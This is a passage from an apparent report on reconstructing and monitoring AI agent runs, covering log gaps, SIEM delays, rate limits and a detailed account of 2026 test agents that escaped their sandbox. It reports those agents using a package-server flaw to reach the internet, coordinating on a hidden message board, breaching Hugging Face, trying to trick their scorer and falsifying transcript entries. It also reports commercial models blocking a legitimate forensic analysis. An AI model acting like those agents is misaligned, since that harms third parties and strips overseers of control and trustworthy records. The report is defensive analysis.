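Even if the company has turned on every log and kept every entry, it still has to work out which entries belong to the same run. Bedrock gives each model call its own request identifier, while Copilot's records refer to a conversation. Google writes Data Access entries to the project whose data the agent accessed, so a run that reads from three projects leaves entries in three places. None of these identifiers automatically carries over from one service to the next.

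The order of an agent's calls can also be unclear from the logs. AWS warns that CloudTrail's log files do not list calls in any particular order. Investigators can sort the entries by time, but the timestamps in AWS's examples are precise only to the second, and an agent can make several calls in a second.

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match log entries by their content. For example, the company's agent might email forty customers about late orders in the same minute, always under the same account. The database log would contain forty customer numbers and the mail log forty addresses, so the investigator could pair each lookup with the email to that customer. This works as long as the agent opened the right records. If it opened Customer A's record while writing to Customer B, the investigator would pair that lookup with the email to Customer A, and the reconstruction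 would not show the mistake that led to the complaint.

The company could have prevented this with little effort. It could have put a run identifier in the optional field for caller-supplied labels in Bedrock's invocation log. It could also have run each task under a separate session name, which AWS includes in the caller's recorded identity. It would have had to set up both measures before the run, and a mail service outside AWS would not receive the identifier unless the agent software passed it on.

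### Running the agent again

If a log is incomplete, giving the agent the same instruction again won't reliably show what it did the first time. Rerunning ordinary software often works because the same program usually takes the same steps when given the same input. An agent, however, produces each token partly by chance, so a second run may word a query differently or call another tool, and the result influences every later choice. If an agent had a 95% chance of repeating each of ten actions, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 60% of the time.

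Even without randomness, rerunning the agent would not recreate the original situation. An employee may have corrected the customer's record since the email went out, the delivery company's service will return the order's current status, and the model provider may have updated the model. A rerun would also repeat the agent's actions. To avoid sending a second email, the company has to replace the real tools with stand-ins that return the original results, which is possible only if it recorded them.

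Repeated runs can still provide evidence about what the agent tends to do. If one of them discloses the same information, the company knows that the agent is capable of the mistake. But twenty clean runs can't rule out a serious fault, because an agent that discloses information in one run in seven has about a 5% chance of completing twenty runs without doing so. New runs also can't establish which record the agent opened on the day of the complaint, however many the company performs.

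### Which losses are permanent

Some records that seem to be missing do exist. CloudTrail's Event history, where many people would look first, never shows data events, even after the customer has enabled them. AWS re:Post's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail* tells users to query the log files instead. On Google Cloud, an investigator with the basic Logs Viewer role can't see Data Access logs in their default location. Microsoft's tools can show an AI conversation without its text because the investigator lacks a permission, as Bertram (2026) explains in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*. In these cases, investigators can recover the evidence with the right query or role, even for old runs.

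Combining logs can also help with past runs. A Copilot Studio audit record and its transcript together show who asked what, and the mail service's copy of a message can supply text that the agent's log omitted. If Copilot's flaw removed a file name, a surviving transcript might contain a summary detailed enough to identify the file. This works only while every party still has its records.

Changing a logging setting affects only later events. If CloudTrail did not log a read in May, enabling data events in June will not create the entry, and the information is permanently lost unless another party recorded it. Records that expired or were dropped by sampling are also permanently lost once no copy remains.

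Obsidian's "cannot" is therefore wrong as a general statement about retrospective review, but it fairly describes many accounts still on default settings, and the affected Copilot records regardless of the customer's settings. A company can check its own logs before anything goes wrong. Bertram suggests sending a harmless made-up prompt through Copilot and checking whether its record and text arrive. A company could test an agent in the same way, by having it look up an invented customer and send an email to a test address, then asking somebody who did not watch the run to reconstruct it from the logs.

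## What could investigators establish after the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use, had to reconstruct what someone else's agents had done when they broke into its production systems. At first it did not know who operated them. Hugging Face, OpenAI, a security vendor and a team of outside researchers have since published reconstructions based on different records, so readers can compare what each kind of record preserved.

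### The intrusion

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, according to its technical report on the incident. ExploitGym is a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments) with no direct route to the internet, but they could install software through a package server called Artifactory.

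In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for ways to cheat. On 8 July they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. The next day they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 11 July they uploaded specially built datasets to Hugging Face. Processing these datasets caused Hugging Face's servers first to reveal credentials and later to run the agents' commands. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

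The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected.

### The logs that Hugging Face used

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. As quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), puts 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on 11 July.

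Most of this detail came from the agents' own logs. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the logs from the application on Modal that the agents were using as a base. They matched the entries to commands and then to Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset servers and programming interface, which helped to show what the commands did inside the platform.

Investigators would have learned much less from the platform's logs alone. The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, so Hugging Face had recorded the traffic but couldn't read it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that investigators identified as exposed. They found the rest once they worked out how to decode the traffic. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a vendor's account, adds that the decoding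 key was in the agents' own logs.

Hugging Face was lucky that the agents had left a detailed log on a machine that belonged to neither company, and that Hugging Face's staff were able to get it. Companies can't count on this, so the incident is better evidence that run-level records are valuable than that a platform's usual logs are adequate.

Some of the platform's logs still helped investigators rule things out. The agents had read an internal database, but network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines, showed that they had not copied it in bulk. The logs also recorded failed attempts. AuthMind, a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations on its credential store. Such records let investigators separate what an intruder tried from what it achieved, and in this attack the difference was large. Hugging Face writes that most of the actions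 "went nowhere", according to the timeline extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

### Using AI to read the logs

The failures also made the successful actions harder to find. Hugging Face considered it impractical to review 17,600 actions by hand, so it used language models. Its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes how agents worked through the log to rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

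Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, so it is hard to know how many of the 17,600 actions the software interpreted correctly.

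The log was also confusing. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security executives, explains in an article for the training company SANS that the logged events were full of the agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access. Hugging Face could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee recommends rebuilding over reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. His advice seems sensible for deciding whether a machine is safe to use, but rebuilding doesn't help establish which data left the company.

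### What Hugging Face could not recover

Hugging Face says it retrieved "some" of the agents' logs and deciphered "most" of the encrypted content, and it counts only the actions it was "able to recover". Its first statement mentioned tens of thousands of automated actions, so the true total may be well above 17,600. The first condition for an auditable run concerned the share of relevant actions that the record contains, and nobody can calculate that share here.

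The two companies' timelines also differ. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full privileges on the Modal application from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed access of this kind to 11:34. Both times may be right if they refer to different agents or rest on different evidence, but seven and a half hours is a large gap between two reconstructions that give times to the minute.

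Investigators found it harder to establish who was behind the attack than what had happened. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's test on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These shared details let the companies match their records, as a run identifier would, though most logs lack one. Until the companies compared them, neither had enough evidence to trace the attack from Hugging Face's servers back to the test.

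It was also unclear how many agents there were. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "an autonomous AI agent". The security vendor HiddenLayer, which studied files that the agents had left in two public repositories, also described a single actor. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of 544 files, uploaded within less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, but could not read many of them because they were encrypted. The files contained a lot of repeated work, such as a method of logging in to a group of machines that had been written at least three times. HiddenLayer concluded that the actor was very capable but had little memory and no coherent strategy. It listed several possible explanations, including multiple agents working in parallel, and said that it could not tell from the files which was correct.

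Researchers with access to OpenAI's records later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Much of the apparent forgetfulness probably came from different agents solving the same problem. An investigator with only the files could describe the tools in detail and still misjudge what kind of attacker had built them.

Investigators also can't tell from the agents' own records who else benefited from the attack. HiddenLayer found working credentials in the public repositories. One, for Hugging Face's cloud account, stayed valid for several hours after an agent posted it, and anyone watching could have copied it.

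### The METR and Redwood investigation

The fullest reconstruction used records that only OpenAI had. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

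OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. Each recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons towards its next step. Many ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from a part of the package server that the agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July.

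With both sources, the investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, and so explain why the attack grew so fast. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of agents left other work to join in. Hugging Face's logs could show the surge in activity on 11 July, but the evidence of what caused it was on OpenAI's servers.

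Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Using the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring program, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and wanted to trick the scorer. OpenAI's report still describes a search for solutions. With 700 agents, both motives were probably present, but Wijk and colleagues had more direct evidence because they could search the agents' reasoning. In that reasoning, which a log of tool calls would not have contained, agents also acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and they joined it anyway.

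#### Gaps and falsified entries

Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much activity their transcripts were missing, which Hugging Face could not do. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main period. Most transcripts lacked small parts, often because the software had reset the agent's environment. Agents had also exchanged some files through other services. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times.

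Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and they can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors use. These findings could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record, but OpenAI does not explain this. Although the share is small, the falsified entries weaken the assumption that a transcript is a neutral account of what an agent did, and they are a good reason to keep a second record that the agent can't access.

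#### The cost of the analysis

The investigators used about $400,000 in GPT-5.6 Sol credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol agents searched the records and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

Wijk and colleagues report that the software made errors they did not catch for some time, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the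 time available without AI.

The material was so hard to read that, until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues mistakenly thought "PHASEONE", a word that appears throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project. It was the name of one of the main coordinating agents, which handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active.

These costs are partly due to the size of the incident. An investigator could read the whole transcript of the customer email in an afternoon without a language model's help. The $400,000 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reviewing an ordinary run, though it may be a reasonable warning to companies that plan to let hundreds of agents work for days.

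The investigation had limited independence. OpenAI did not pay for it, but it agreed on the questions in advance, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The agreement excluded questions about how effective OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were. The public account of why OpenAI did not stop its agents sooner therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

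### Why earlier signals did not stop the agents

Both companies had live monitoring, and in both it produced alerts.

At Hugging Face, software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several weak signals and flagged the compromise. Accounts differ on what went wrong. According to noze, the alerts were not correlated while the attack was under way. But Hugging Face says that correlation revealed the attack, and Cato Networks (2026), another security vendor, also says that the software connected the signals. These accounts are easier to reconcile with noze's other criticism, that the system did not rate the alerts as severe enough. Lee similarly says that the agents' early probes were each too minor to attract anyone's attention.

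The timing suggests that Hugging Face's software had most likely detected something over the weekend, but nobody who could act on it had looked. The agents first got data out of the company's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action was more than 57 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

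The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face ended it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why the runs stopped. The remaining agents still did serious damage by downloading the private code repositories on 13 July.

OpenAI had more warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Staff investigated, correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, and discovered that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

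By then the agents had controlled the package server as administrators for a day. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' activity made the server fail. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew of. However, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

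The dates in the table below come from the companies' own accounts, except the end date of the Hugging Face intrusion, which comes from noze and from Wijk and colleagues.

| What the agents did | Date of action | Date of discovery | Who noticed, and by what means | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages through OpenAI's package server, then reached the internet | 12 May (messages), 26 May (internet) | Around 26 May | An OpenAI team; means not disclosed | Nothing at the time |
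| Took control of the package server | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | OpenAI's responders, after an alert about network scanning and another when the server failed | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | About 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted sorting of alerts; OpenAI, through credentials in stored files | Many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face cut network access on 13 July |
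| Gained administrator access to OpenAI's own machines | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI, through an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

The episode of 19 July came closest to successful near-real-time detection. The alert came at 12:03, while the agents were still working, but OpenAI's staff did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords and keys from OpenAI's store, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Even an alert within minutes would have been of limited use, because OpenAI needed hours to decide what it meant.

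OpenAI now says that its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and tool actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents set up their new message board more than two days before the breach and discussed their plans openly. But it is the company's own claim about an incident it had already studied, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. And when an alert did reach the right people on 27 June, they let the test continue.

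The more promising change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind an alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on duty in June would probably have had to stop the test, since their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real.

OpenAI's staff also reviewed records of millions of earlier training and testing runs, and found things that none of its alerts had revealed. An agent had first written a file to the package server on 20 April, almost three months before the breach. Agents had also probed their surroundings more and more often during one training run, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Chan and colleagues expected activity logs to be good for finding this kind of slow change. The records showed how the behaviour developed, but OpenAI learned this too late to protect Hugging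 Face.

### Other cases, and the ones nobody reports

Investigators have reconstructed other attacks from agents' own logs. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes human attackers who ran two commercial coding agents on one machine. Investigators later recovered the complete logs from that machine. The logs contained over 1,000 sessions, including the attackers' instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. The logs and other files on the machine documented breaches of at least 14 companies. There was again too much to read, so the investigators had Claude write a program to help sort it.

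In both cases, investigators used detailed records of the runs to reconstruct what the agents had done, but only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems. Quicker discovery does not necessarily prevent harm either. The internal agent at Meta that Srikumar and Nguyen mention exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. That is much faster than the nine days OpenAI needed to connect its agents with Hugging Face, but long enough for somebody to copy the data.

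These incidents are not a representative sample. The public knows of them because somebody noticed the agents, enough evidence survived to investigate, and a company or researcher decided to publish. An agent that leaves few records is less likely to be discovered, and if it is, its operator has less to publish. Reconstruction therefore probably fails more often than the published cases suggest. Typical discovery times may also be longer, because incidents that nobody has noticed are not counted. Publication can come well after discovery. OpenAI knew in early July that agents had taken control of its package server, and it told the server's developer about the flaw on 6 July, but it described the episode publicly only in August, after Hugging Face had disclosed the later intrusion.

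## Can a SIEM detect data that moves within minutes?

Most large companies would start by monitoring their agents with the SIEM they already own. It can help only if it receives the records while there is still data to protect, and if harmful runs look different from normal ones in those records. Product documentation is fairly clear about the timing, but there is much less evidence on whether harmful runs look different.

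### From an event to a response

Suppose a hidden instruction in an incoming email leads the company's customer-service agent to copy customer records to an outside address. At 14:00 the agent reads the first record. The database writes an entry in its audit log if the company has turned on logging for reads. The cloud service delivers that entry some time later, usually in a file with many others.

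Some services send these files to the SIEM, while others require the SIEM to fetch them. According to Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability*, one commercial monitoring service checks Microsoft's systems for new sign-in records every minute, for accounts that Microsoft considers at risk every five minutes, and for security alerts every ten minutes. It also rechecks periods up to several hours in the past because some records arrive late.

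The SIEM stores the entry and normalises it, converting it to a common format so that one search can cover logs with different field names. Humio's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for CrowdStrike's LogScale, distinguishes the delay before a record reaches the system from the delay inside it. LogScale keeps both the event time and the arrival time, so a company can measure how late each source's records arrive instead of relying on the provider's figure.

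Next, the SIEM searches the stored records using rules. A rule is a saved query with a condition, such as one account reading more than 1,000 customer records in five minutes. If the records meet the condition, the SIEM raises an alert. An analyst then has to decide whether the alert is genuine, and someone with the authority to revoke the agent's credential has to do it. These last stages can take longer than all the others. Hugging Face's alert-sorting software had most likely detected the July intrusion over the weekend, but the intrusion continued until Monday.

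### How late the records arrive

| Source | Published time until a record is available |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit search: email, files, Teams | Typically 60 to 90 minutes |
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average |
| Google Workspace: Drive, Gmail, Gemini | A couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace: Calendar | Tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours |
| Google Workspace: outside applications' access tokens | A couple of hours |
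| Azure Monitor, the log store under Microsoft Sentinel | Seconds to a few minutes on average |

Microsoft doesn't guarantee how soon its audit records will be available, and those for less central services can take longer than 90 minutes. It used to publish a table listing a time for each service, either 30 minutes or 24 hours, but removed it in April 2022, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. The current figure applies to searches of the audit log. A SIEM may receive some of the same events sooner through Microsoft's Defender products, which keep their own tables of email and cloud activity.

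AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* also states that CloudTrail's five minutes is an average and is not guaranteed. Tracebit, a security vendor, reports that its software processes CloudTrail records within seconds of receiving them, so most of its detection delay comes from waiting for AWS to deliver them. Other products add more delay. In 2024, a customer of Panther, which sells a SIEM, asked about a delay of about 15 minutes between event and alert. Panther replied that the delay was reasonable and that it had no fix for it.

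Google's reported delays vary the most, and the long ones matter for monitoring agents. Token events record an outside application's access to someone's account, which is how many agents connect to Gmail or Drive. Google says Drive activity appears after a couple of minutes but token events take a couple of hours, so an analyst might see an agent opening files long before seeing who authorized it. Google also warns that delays can be longer and that a few events may never appear. Panther's *Why do I experience delays in parsing Google Workspace events* gives an example from December 2022 in which a record reached the SIEM two and a half hours after the event.

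The SIEM's own processing is usually a small part of the delay. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Log data ingestion time in Azure Monitor* gives an average between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, and a later version for Microsoft's Chinese cloud gives less than 10 seconds.

### How often the rules run

A scheduled rule in Microsoft Sentinel can run at any interval from five minutes to 14 days. Microsoft delays each run by five minutes so that late records can arrive. Sentinel's near-real-time rules run every minute with a two-minute delay, but a customer can have only 50 of them. Microsoft says these rules offer no advantage if the source delivers its records late.

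A rule may also miss a late record entirely. In an example from Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules*, a rule runs every five minutes and searches for events from the previous five. One record arrives two minutes late, after the first search has run. By the second search, the event is more than five minutes old, so the rule never produces an alert. The example seems to leave out the built-in wait, which should cover a two-minute delay but not the hour or more that a Microsoft 365 record can take. Customers can fix this by searching a longer period and selecting records by when they arrived, but a company that hasn't measured its delays may not know it has the problem.

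### How much data can leave in the meantime

Suppose the agent reads 50 records a second, the audit log takes five minutes to deliver each entry, a rule runs every five minutes, and the security team needs ten minutes to assess the alert and revoke the credential. The case is invented, but the delivery time matches CloudTrail's average and the interval is the shortest that Sentinel allows for a scheduled rule. The number of records exposed is the rate of reading multiplied by the total delay:

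records exposed = rate × (delivery + wait for the rule + response)

At worst, the first entry arrives just after the rule has run and waits the full five minutes for the next run. The total is then 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, in which the agent reads 60,000 records. On average, the entry waits half as long for the rule, so the total is 17.5 minutes and the agent reads 52,500 records.

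The worst case is 20 minutes only if every log entry arrives on time. Panther's customer saw 15 minutes from event to alert, which would bring the total to 25 minutes and 75,000 records. Sentinel's built-in wait could have the same effect if it adds to the delivery time rather than overlapping with it.

Many companies have fewer than 60,000 customers. At 50 records a second, the agent would read a database of 15,000 customers in five minutes, just as the first log entry reached the SIEM. A faster rule or analyst couldn't have kept any of those records from being read, although the company would know sooner that it had to notify its customers.

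The rate is the least certain of the four numbers. An agent that looks up one customer at a time and waits for the model between calls might read a record every five seconds, or 240 in 20 minutes. To read 50 a second, it would have to write a script, use an export tool or work alongside many other agents. A single query could be faster still, because a database can return a whole table in seconds if nothing limits the result size.

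#### Limiting the rate

If the database limits the agent to 100 records a minute, the agent can read at most 2,000 records in the same 20 minutes. That is a thirtieth of the original number, without faster detection. The limit has to count records instead of requests, or one large query would get around it.

A rate limit can also make detection harder. Sentinel applies a rule's threshold separately to each run of the rule. An agent limited to 100 records a minute reads only 500 in the five minutes between runs, so a rule with a threshold of 1,000 would never produce an alert. The agent could then read for a day and collect 144,000 records, more than twice as many as without a limit. To benefit from the limit, the company has to lower the threshold or set an alert for repeated attempts to exceed the limit.

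The limit also has to cover all the company's agents together. If each one had its own allowance of 100 records a minute, a group of 700, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, could read 70,000 a minute. A shared limit of 100 would slow some legitimate work, though. A monthly report that draws on 50,000 records would take more than eight hours, so the company would probably exempt the reporting agent, and somebody could then misuse the exemption.

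### Faster rules and automatic containment

SIEM vendors can reply that the worked case describes an outdated set-up. Newer systems check records as they stream in and can respond to a match without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft claims that continuous rules in its Defender portal detect threats immediately, no longer depend on quick ingestion, and can trigger a preset response as soon as they find a match.

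The table below applies these improvements to the worked case. It allows up to three minutes for a near-real-time rule, based on Sentinel's documentation, and assumes that automatic containment is instant.

| Set-up | Longest delay | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rule, ten-minute response | 20 minutes | 60,000 |
| Near-real-time rule, ten-minute response | 18 minutes | 54,000 |
| Scheduled rule, automatic containment | 10 minutes | 30,000 |
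| Near-real-time rule, automatic containment | 8 minutes | 24,000 |
| Scheduled rule, ten-minute response, 90-minute delivery | 105 minutes | 315,000 |
| Scheduled rule, ten-minute response, limit of 100 records a minute | 20 minutes | 2,000 |

The faster rule reduces the number of exposed records by only a tenth, because delivery and response take most of the time. Automatic containment halves the number. With both, twelve times as many records are still exposed as with the rate limit, because neither can start until the source delivers its log. A source that delivered within seconds would change this result. With no delivery delay, a near-real-time rule and automatic containment would take at most three minutes, and 9,000 records would be exposed.

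Automatic containment is also limited by the available actions. Microsoft's *Create custom detection rules* lists actions on devices, files, users and emails, such as isolating a file or disabling a user. If the agent works under an employee's account, disabling the user blocks the employee too. If twenty agents share one account, disabling it to contain one agent blocks them all. Disabling a user prevents new sign-ins, but an agent that has already signed in might keep working until its session ends.

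False alarms therefore do harm, and companies will want to automate the response only where they are rare. A rule that flags an account suddenly reading 50 records a second may cause few of them. It is much harder to write such a rule for an agent that sends one email it should not have sent.

### When every request looks normal

A SIEM that received every record instantly could still miss the disclosure in the customer email. The agent used a valid credential and called the database and the mail service through their ordinary interfaces. Looking up a customer and sending an email are each normal, but in combination they disclosed information from one customer's record to someone who should not have had it.

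Attackers have long used stolen passwords to pass as employees, so the problem isn't new. But an employee who opens a customer's file and writes to a competitor does so from a particular laptop during particular hours. An agent may run on a server at any time of day, and agents on an employee's own computer are hard to tell apart from that employee. Shteinberg (2026) warns in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a Microsoft post, that such agents act on behalf of the user and can reach any cloud systems, files and email that the user's identity can.

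To detect a harmful sequence, a rule has to link a read in one log to a send in another. Defender's continuous rules can't do this because each can search only one table, so a rule can search AWS CloudTrail records or email records, but not both. Sentinel's near-real-time rules can now refer to more than one table, though Microsoft recommends using Defender's custom rules to create new rules. In Defender, a company that needs the link has to use a scheduled rule, which can run as often as every five minutes if all the data is in Sentinel, but otherwise at most once an hour.

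A SIEM rule can't link a database read to an email until both log entries arrive. If the database entry takes five minutes and the mail entry takes an hour, the rule can't match them for at least an hour. Even if the entries share a run identifier, a match shows only that the agent read a record and then sent a message, which is what the company built it to do. An analyst would need the text of the message to tell whether it contained the wrong information.

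### What behavioural baselines can detect

Many SIEMs try to get around this problem with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what an account normally does, such as how many records it reads in an hour and which services it contacts. The software gives new activity a higher score the further it departs from this baseline. Security teams have used this method for years to find stolen accounts and dishonest employees, and vendors now offer it for agents. Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* (2026) describes one such product. Darktrace (2026) announced that it would send Microsoft's agent portal a signal when an agent departs from how the customer's organisation normally operates. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and Darktrace's announcement includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

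Baselines should work well for agents with narrow jobs. If an order-status agent normally reads 35 to 45 records an hour, the company can set an alarm at 60, and an agent that reads 50 a second would trigger it within two seconds. A new destination is also a good signal. If an agent has contacted the same three services for months and then sends data to a fourth, that deserves attention even if the amount is small.

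It is harder to set an alarm for an agent whose work varies. Suppose a research agent reads ten records in one hour and 5,000 in the next, depending on what employees ask. An alarm set below 5,000 would go off during ordinary work, while one set higher would let a misled agent take 5,000 records an hour unnoticed. The company can learn a separate baseline for each kind of task, but then it needs to know which task the agent was doing. That information is in the instruction, which the audit log probably doesn't contain. The baseline may also become inaccurate when the company changes the model or adds a tool. If the agent has behaved badly from the start, the software will learn to treat that behaviour as normal.

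When harmful runs are rare, most alerts are false alarms, which can delay the response to genuine ones. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which is harmful, and the software flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of normal ones. These are good rates, but the security team would still get about 100 false alarms a day and, on most days, one genuine alert. At five minutes each, checking the alerts would take more than eight hours. The ten-minute response in the worked case assumes that the genuine alert does not have to wait behind the others.

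### What Microsoft Defender XDR receives

Some SIEM problems come from missing agent data. Microsoft has begun to supply more of this data to its own security products, including Defender XDR, which detects attacks across email, devices, accounts and cloud services. Microsoft promises "comprehensive observability" of all agent activities in Defender through Agent 365, its system for managing agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a walkthrough for the security company Compass Security, describes more limited observability.

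| Kind of agent | Does Defender's agent monitoring cover it? |
|---|---|
| Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry or Copilot's Agent Builder | Yes |
| Agents built on other companies' systems | If the developer used Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit |
| Coding and desktop agents on employees' computers | Yes, in preview, for supported products |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot | No; a separate connector can bring their audit records into Sentinel |

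If the company in the customer email example had built its agent on Amazon Bedrock without Microsoft's kit, Defender's agent monitoring would not cover the run. The company could still import CloudTrail's records into Sentinel, but they would have the same delays and omissions as in CloudTrail.

Defender can receive much more data about the agents it covers than a conventional audit log contains. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that Defender inspects the prompts and responses of agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry. Microsoft also collects audit logs from Copilot Studio agents and puts agent data into advanced hunting, a search tool where security teams write their own rules. Each managed agent has its own identity in Microsoft's directory, with an owner, a sign-in log and a risk score, so an analyst can separate the agent's activity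 from an employee's.

Much of this depends on settings. The customer needs either an Agent 365 licence or the more expensive E7 plan. An administrator has to turn on the main feature and connect Microsoft 365's logs. A separate setting for Copilot Studio lets Defender inspect each tool call before the agent carries it out. The default protection rule only records what it finds, and Scalzi recommends adding one that blocks. Another setting collects conversation excerpts as evidence, and Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from them. That is good for privacy, but if the removed text is the leaked customer data, the analyst may be unable to tell what the agent disclosed.

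On employees' computers, Defender's sensor reads data through interfaces that the agent's developer provides. The supported products are Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. For agents without such an interface, Defender can inspect network requests. Scalzi warns that these features are available only in Defender's beta version and that companies should try them on a few devices first.

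Sentinel stores Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records in a table called CopilotActivity, which is not on Microsoft's list of tables that support continuous rules, the fastest kind. A company can still write a scheduled rule for that table, or rely on Microsoft's built-in detections for the agents that Defender monitors.

### How fast are real intrusions?

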